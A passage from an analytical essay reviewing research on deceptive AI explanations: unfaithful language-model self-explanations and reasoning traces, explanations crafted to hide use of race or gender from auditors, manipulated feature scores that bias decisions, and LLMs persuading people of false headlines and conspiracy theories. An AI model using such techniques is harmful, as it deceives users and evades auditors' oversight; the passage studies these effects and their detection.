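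Ehsan and Riedl point out that someone else could now exploit the effect, for instance by displaying manipulated numbers to win trust. They also warn against treating lack of intent as an excuse. Their argument does not resolve the intermediate case of a designer who learns about a pitfall and leaves it in place.

Suppose a company's own tests show that customers trust its investment app more when it displays numbers they can't interpret. If the company keeps the numbers in order to raise trust, that purpose makes the display a dark pattern from then on, even though the screen has not changed and its designer meant no harm. If the company keeps them only because a redesign would cost money, "negligent" seems a better word, since it would be equally willing to use a display that misled nobody. A fair way to tell the two cases apart is to offer the company a free, harmless replacement and see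 whether it accepts.

Knowledge of this kind is also easier to prove than the original designer's intent, because test reports, complaints and published audits have dates. A software fault was a plausible excuse for TikTok's false message about comments when auditors found it, but it would be a weaker excuse if the message still appeared several years later.

### A language model's account of its own answer

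Language models make the question of intent harder because they produce explanations on request, and nobody writes or checks the individual sentences. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that these texts are not explanations.

A model gives an answer by predicting one word (or piece of a word) after another. If the user then asks why it gave that answer, the model predicts more words in the same way, without using a record of its training data, its internal weights or the calculations behind the answer. There is therefore no more reason to believe the explanation than the answer. Sarkar calls such an explanation an "exoplanation", because it comes from outside the process it appears to describe. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, but the explanation is still an exoplanation.

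Sarkar then argues that letting a system present such a text as an explanation to a user who expects one "should therefore be considered a dark pattern".

The word "cannot" in his title depends on the model having no access to information about the process, in which case, he writes, its account could not possibly reflect that process. But a standard language model computes each new word using intermediate results from all the earlier words, including those of the answer. Some information about how the answer came about is therefore accessible to the model. Whether the model uses it to give a truthful account is an empirical question, and training may never have rewarded it for doing so.

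A further complication is the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that many newer models write before their answer. Since the model draws on this text, the trace can be part of what caused the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. It may still leave out whatever mattered most. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite two 2025 studies, by Chen and colleagues and by Arcuschin and colleagues, which found that models are not always faithful to their traces. They also cite experiments, several from their own group, in which traces did not need to make sense for the answers to be right. Even when a trace is faithful, users may not see it, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show them a summary instead.

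"Not always faithful" is a much weaker claim than "cannot", so the evidence supports only a more modest version of the first step: a model's account of itself may be true but is not reliable. That is enough to cause trouble, because readers can't tell a faithful account from an unfaithful one by how it sounds.

Sarkar illustrates the harm with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were. This reply was a false statement about the world, not about the model's workings. A perfectly faithful report of how the network produced the citations would have helped them less than searching a legal database. Sarkar partly agrees, since he thinks most users need help deciding whether an output is right more than they need a description of the mechanism.

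The second step requires someone with a purpose, at least by Brignull's definition. The model's developers did not write the misleading sentence and may well have trained the model to be helpful, so the natural place to look for a purpose is the interface. A company decides whether to label a text "reasoning" or "possible justification", and whether to add a warning. By the standard suggested above for the investment app, a misleading label is a pitfall while the company does not know that the text is unreliable. Once it knows, the label is negligent, or a dark pattern if the company keeps it to gain users' trust. Developers can hardly claim ignorance now, but traces also have innocent uses, since they improve the models' answers and some users want to inspect them. Sarkar calls every such display a dark pattern, which ignores the company's reasons.

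His proposed remedy would be easy to implement. When a user asks for an explanation, the system could reply that it cannot explain its own behaviour, then give arguments for and against its answer. The blanket disclaimer claims more than the evidence supports, but the idea of giving arguments for and against has since been tested.

### Wrong answers with good arguments

Palod and colleagues recruited 25 people for each of five conditions. All were high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems. Everyone saw eight mathematics, physics or chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four groups also saw one type of explanation, which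 was the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a justification of the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Answers judged correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
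| One-sided justification | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. In their figures, false trust was highest when people saw no explanation, although they write that traces and one-sided justifications significantly increased it compared with no explanation. In a footnote, they attribute the high rate without explanations to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but they assigned people to conditions at random, so the other groups should have known just as little.

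There is also little evidence that these explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are right. People with a reasoning trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people without explanations, and no more of the wrong ones. One-sided justifications raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 7 points, by a rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent. By the same calculation, the trace's benefit on right answers is about twice its standard error, which makes it the clearest of all the differences from the group without explanations.

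The paper's significance tests compare each condition only with the two-sided arguments. Compared with people given two-sided arguments, people given one-sided justifications were significantly more likely to accept wrong answers (p = 0.017), and people given no explanation judged significantly fewer answers correctly (p = 0.032). These were the only two significant results among twelve tests of people's judgements, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The tests therefore provide some evidence that two-sided arguments protect people better than one-sided justifications, but no evidence that traces or one-sided justifications are worse than no explanation.

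The doubt that two-sided arguments raise is also less useful when the AI makes fewer mistakes. In the experiment, people with traces and people with two-sided arguments both judged about 60% of answers correctly. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, those with traces would judge 72% correctly and those with two-sided arguments 66%.

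The experiment better supports Sarkar's worry on another point. Participants said that 83% of the one-sided justifications had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the reasoning traces. But the justifications could not have reported how DeepSeek R1 reached its answers, because a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them afterwards, under instructions to explain why each answer was correct, including the half that were wrong. A user who asks a chatbot why its answer is correct gives much the same instruction.

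## Explanations built to mislead: what the experiments show

An explanation with high fidelity is not necessarily faithful, so a system's owner can mislead people with an explanation that matches every decision the system makes. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, proved this with a simple system. Each case has two features, one that users are happy for the system to use and one that they would prohibit, and the two always have the same value. The system gives a positive decision whenever the prohibited feature is zero or more, but the explanation attributes the decision to the permitted feature being zero or more. Because the features always match, the explanation predicts every output correctly, and an auditor would measure its fidelity as 100%.

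Real features rarely match so neatly, but several permitted ones together can often stand in for a prohibited one, as a postcode can partly reveal race. Lakkaraju and Bastani also worked out how good the stand-ins need to be. Suppose the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the system in 2% of cases, the best model without the prohibited features disagrees with the system in 3%, and keeping those features out of an explanation of that model adds another 1% disagreement. Then some explanation that never mentions the prohibited features disagrees with the system in at most 2 + (2 × 3) + 1 = 9% of cases, so the owner can hide those features if users accept 91% fidelity.

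### Law students and a bail model

To test whether such explanations fool people, Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail decision should or should not use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted to see previous jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored the two approved facts. They showed 41 of the students either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations with fidelities between 97.3% and 98.9%, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

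| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the approved facts | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 70% |
| Explanation with the approved facts, but not race or gender | 88% |

The groups were tiny. The percentages fit 1 of 11, 1 of 10, 7 of 10 and 7 of 8 students, which accounts for only 39 of the 41. Even so, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between students who saw race and gender in the explanation and those who did not, though it could easily explain the gap between 70% and 88%. The study is good evidence that hiding an objectionable factor increases trust, but almost no evidence that adding reassuring ones does. Most students whose explanation left out race and gender trusted the model even though the researchers had told all the students that the explanations showed correlations,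 not causes.

As a remedy, Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the remaining six students a tool that let them question the model, for example about how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The result is encouraging, but six people are too few to establish much. The tool also gave accurate answers, and an owner who wanted to conceal the use of race would be unlikely to supply one that did.

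### Several true explanations of one decision

A system's owner may be able to mislead people without giving a false reason, because one decision can have several distinct explanations. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical loan applicant who is rejected and told that the lender would have approved her with an income above $3,000, ten more years in her job and a loan $100,000 smaller. The lender deliberately doesn't tell her that it would also have approved her if she had been a man.

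Both statements are true, and the lender gives the one that causes it no trouble. The lender in the example of nebulous prioritisation could likewise have cited income instead of the divorce. Explanations can also be unstable. Martens and colleagues note that a popular method for ranking a model's inputs can name different "important" features when run twice on the same case, so a provider could keep whichever result it preferred.

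Providers often have innocent reasons for choosing one explanation over another, so the choice alone proves little about their motives. A developer looking for a fault, for example, needs detail that would overwhelm a customer. The applicant would do better to ask directly whether her gender made a difference, because a lender could not truthfully deny that it did.

### Altered explanations that steer decisions

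Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested a more systematic kind of deception. They recorded how 272 people made decisions when given an AI's recommendation and an explanation that scored how much each feature or word had contributed to it. They used these records to train a model to predict what a person would decide. They then changed the scores until the model predicted the decision they wanted, while making sure the scores still added up to support the AI's recommendation. They did not change the recommendations and did not need access to the AI that produced them.

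New participants each judged fifteen cases in one of four tasks. They had to decide whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. Some saw ordinary explanations, while others saw explanations altered to make their decisions less fair, for example by pushing them to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not.

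Li and Yin measured unfairness by the difference in false positive and false negative rates between the groups being judged. For reoffending, a false positive is someone the participant wrongly expects to reoffend. The table also covers explanations that Li and Yin altered to help people decide correctly.

| Task | People shown ordinary / biasing / helpful explanations | Significant increase in unfairness | Significant gain in accuracy |
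|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 151 / 82 / 77 | False positives only | Yes |
| Reoffending | 160 / 92 / 84 | False positives only | Yes |
| Biased text | 119 / 71 / 69 | False negatives only | Yes |
| Toxic text | 173 / 65 / 46 | Neither (false positives p < 0.1) | No |

Three of the eight fairness results were significant at the 5% level. That is more than chance would normally produce, but it doesn't fully support Li and Yin's conclusion that altered explanations "easily" influence people's behaviour.

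Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and satisfying as the ordinary ones, with no significant differences. Li and Yin take this to mean that people generally fail to detect the manipulation. But each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with. As with placebic explanations, satisfaction surveys would probably not reveal the manipulation.

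The helpful alterations are a hard case for the idea of a dark pattern because they misled people about the system while giving them more accurate beliefs about the world. Li and Yin combined people's independent judgements with the AI's recommendation, which generally gave better answers than either alone. They then altered the scores in the explanations to push people towards those answers. Accuracy rose in three tasks but not in the toxic text task, where people using ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

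This is not a dark pattern by Brignull's definition, because whoever altered the explanations had the user's interests in mind. It is still deception, and there are good reasons to object to it. A user who reads a credit explanation to find out how the lender treated her gets a false answer, even if the decision is good. Users also can't tell helpful tampering from harmful tampering, so they would have to rely on the owner's continued goodwill. The deception also seems avoidable, because a company that has a better answer than its AI's recommendation could show people that answer. People might ignore it, and a doctor or judge who wrongly ignores it could do real harm, so honesty may lead to worse decisions. But the company should at least have to show that the honest version works less well, which Li and Yin did not test.

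### False reasons for false claims

Other experiments concern explanations that mislead people about the world. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans rate headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, sometimes wrongly, and participants could revise their rating. In half of the design, the label came with an explanation written by GPT-3, a language model now several generations old; the other half used only the label. The researchers selected the explanations for relevance and coherence because they wanted to test deception at its most effective.

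| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a wrong label on belief | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

All four effects were statistically significant. This is some of the clearest evidence that a false explanation has a larger effect than a false statement alone, whereas in the 2026 false-trust study, one-sided justifications raised acceptance of wrong exam answers only slightly. But the bare label accounts for about 70% of the combined effect in both columns, so a supposed fact-checker that gave wrong verdicts without reasons would still have done most of the damage.

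The paper's title refers to another result, that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues did not preregister this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect how far people's ratings could move. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can go up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one.

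Deceptive explanations of false headlines were significantly less convincing when the conclusion didn't follow from the reasons given, but the researchers found no such effect for true headlines. People who scored well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were no better protected against deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were more likely to believe false headlines that came with a deceptive explanation.

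### Newer models

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested 205 people with explanations from Llama 3.3, a much more capable model than GPT-3. Each person saw 40 exam questions, each with an AI's answer and a persuasive explanation of it. Ten answers were right and thirty were wrong. Fan and colleagues report nearly identical trust, at 4.59 out of 7 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones.

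Those averages cover only the roughly 65% of ratings that people attributed to the explanation. When people relied on their own knowledge, trust was 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. Across all ratings, right answers scored 0.37 points higher than wrong ones. Using only the ratings attributed to the explanation is also somewhat circular, because it leaves out many cases where people knew enough to notice a mistake.

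The study also does not show how much the persuasive style contributed, because it had no separate control group that saw the same wrong answers with plain explanations. It compared right answers with wrong ones, using the same styles for both. The nearest evidence is that explanations citing sources or statistics earned more trust than those without them in nearly every subject.

On easy questions, people trusted right answers more than wrong ones (4.98 versus 3.69). On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more, by 0.20 points. They also trusted wrong answers more than right ones in medicine and business, but much less in mathematics. Fan and colleagues treated every rating as independent although each person gave forty, so the small reversal on hard questions is less certain than its p-value of 0.009 suggests. The broader pattern is plausible, because people can't correct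 an explanation in a subject they don't know.

In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 602 people to read arguments that a version of Claude had written about policies such as allowing lab-grown meat. Eight groups each read arguments using one deceptive strategy, another group read arguments using a mixture, and a control group read only factual arguments. When the argument opposed the reader's existing view, only two of the eight strategies changed opinions significantly more than factual arguments did: inventing or selectively presenting evidence, and being vague and leaving the reader to disprove the claim. The other six, which included appeals to emotion and fake authorities, did not.

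In interviews with ten more people, Yeo and colleagues found that some distrusted a statistic but still accepted the argument. One called a number "too absurdly high" but thought the situation could be possible without it. The arguments were about policy rather than a system's decisions, so they bear only indirectly on dark patterns of explainability. But they suggest that people who spot a false detail can still be misled if the story around it sounds reasonable.

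### Conspiracy theories and corrections

The largest of these projects also used conversations instead of explanation facilities. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for the theory or against it. With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory, and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. A version without safeguards produced similar results.

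Correction worked well. After the version without safeguards argued for a theory, participants learned in a second conversation that the AI had misled them, and saw its false claims rebutted. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. But the correction came immediately, and from the people responsible for the deception. A company that gives false explanations to profit from them has no reason to do the same.

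Costello and colleagues also told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The rise in belief shrank by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before. In about 15% of conversations the model failed to argue for the theory, often because the facts it presented led it to argue against the theory instead. But true statements could still mislead. Belief rose by 5.1 points even in the most accurate quarter of these conversations. The model could select suggestive facts and leave out the context, much as the lender did with its true but convenient explanation.

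The final experiment used four newer models, all since superseded. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for them or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. An owner's wish to deceive is therefore not always enough, because the model must also comply.

### Detecting deceptive explanations

Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, studied systems that classify texts and highlight the words behind each decision. They created deceptive explanations by omitting certain words or distorting the importance of all of them, and confirmed in an experiment with 200 people that such explanations can fool readers. Detection software could identify the deception with more than 80% accuracy if it had enough knowledge of the domain. In practice, this meant training it on examples already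 labelled as honest or deceptive. A company's customers are unlikely to have such examples.

An accuracy of 80% is also less useful than it sounds if deception is rare. If one explanation in a hundred is deceptive and the software is 80% accurate on both honest and deceptive ones, then out of 10,000 explanations it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 1,980. Only about 4% of the flagged explanations would be deceptive. The flags could still help a regulator decide where to look, but they would be a poor basis for an accusation.

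Schneider and colleagues proved that some deception cannot be detected without outside knowledge. For example, if a system consistently calls cats dogs and dogs cats, and gives matching explanations, people who don't already know the animals cannot tell that it is wrong. They also proved that if two cases differ in only one feature and the system decides them differently, that feature must have affected the decision, even if the explanation omits it.

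This test would expose the lender that concealed its use of gender if someone could submit the same application twice with only the gender changed. A single applicant gets only one decision and usually can't do this. A collection of past decisions wouldn't always be enough either. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's example, the permitted and prohibited features always match, so no two real cases differ in only one of them. An auditor would have to invent cases in which the features differ and run them through the system, which requires the owner's cooperation or a legal power to compel it.

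Schneider and colleagues also propose a method that needs no labelled examples. An investigator trains several stand-in models on the system's published decisions, explains those models with a trusted method, and checks whether the owner's explanations look unusual by comparison. This could catch a crude omission, but it would probably miss the perfectly matched features, because a stand-in could learn to use either feature and the false explanation would look as normal as the true one.

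Automated fact-checking can find invented evidence in explanations written by language models. Costello and colleagues used it on the conversations they studied, and rated about 23% of the standard GPT-4o's claims false when it argued for a conspiracy theory. But fact-checking can't catch an explanation that misleads with true statements.
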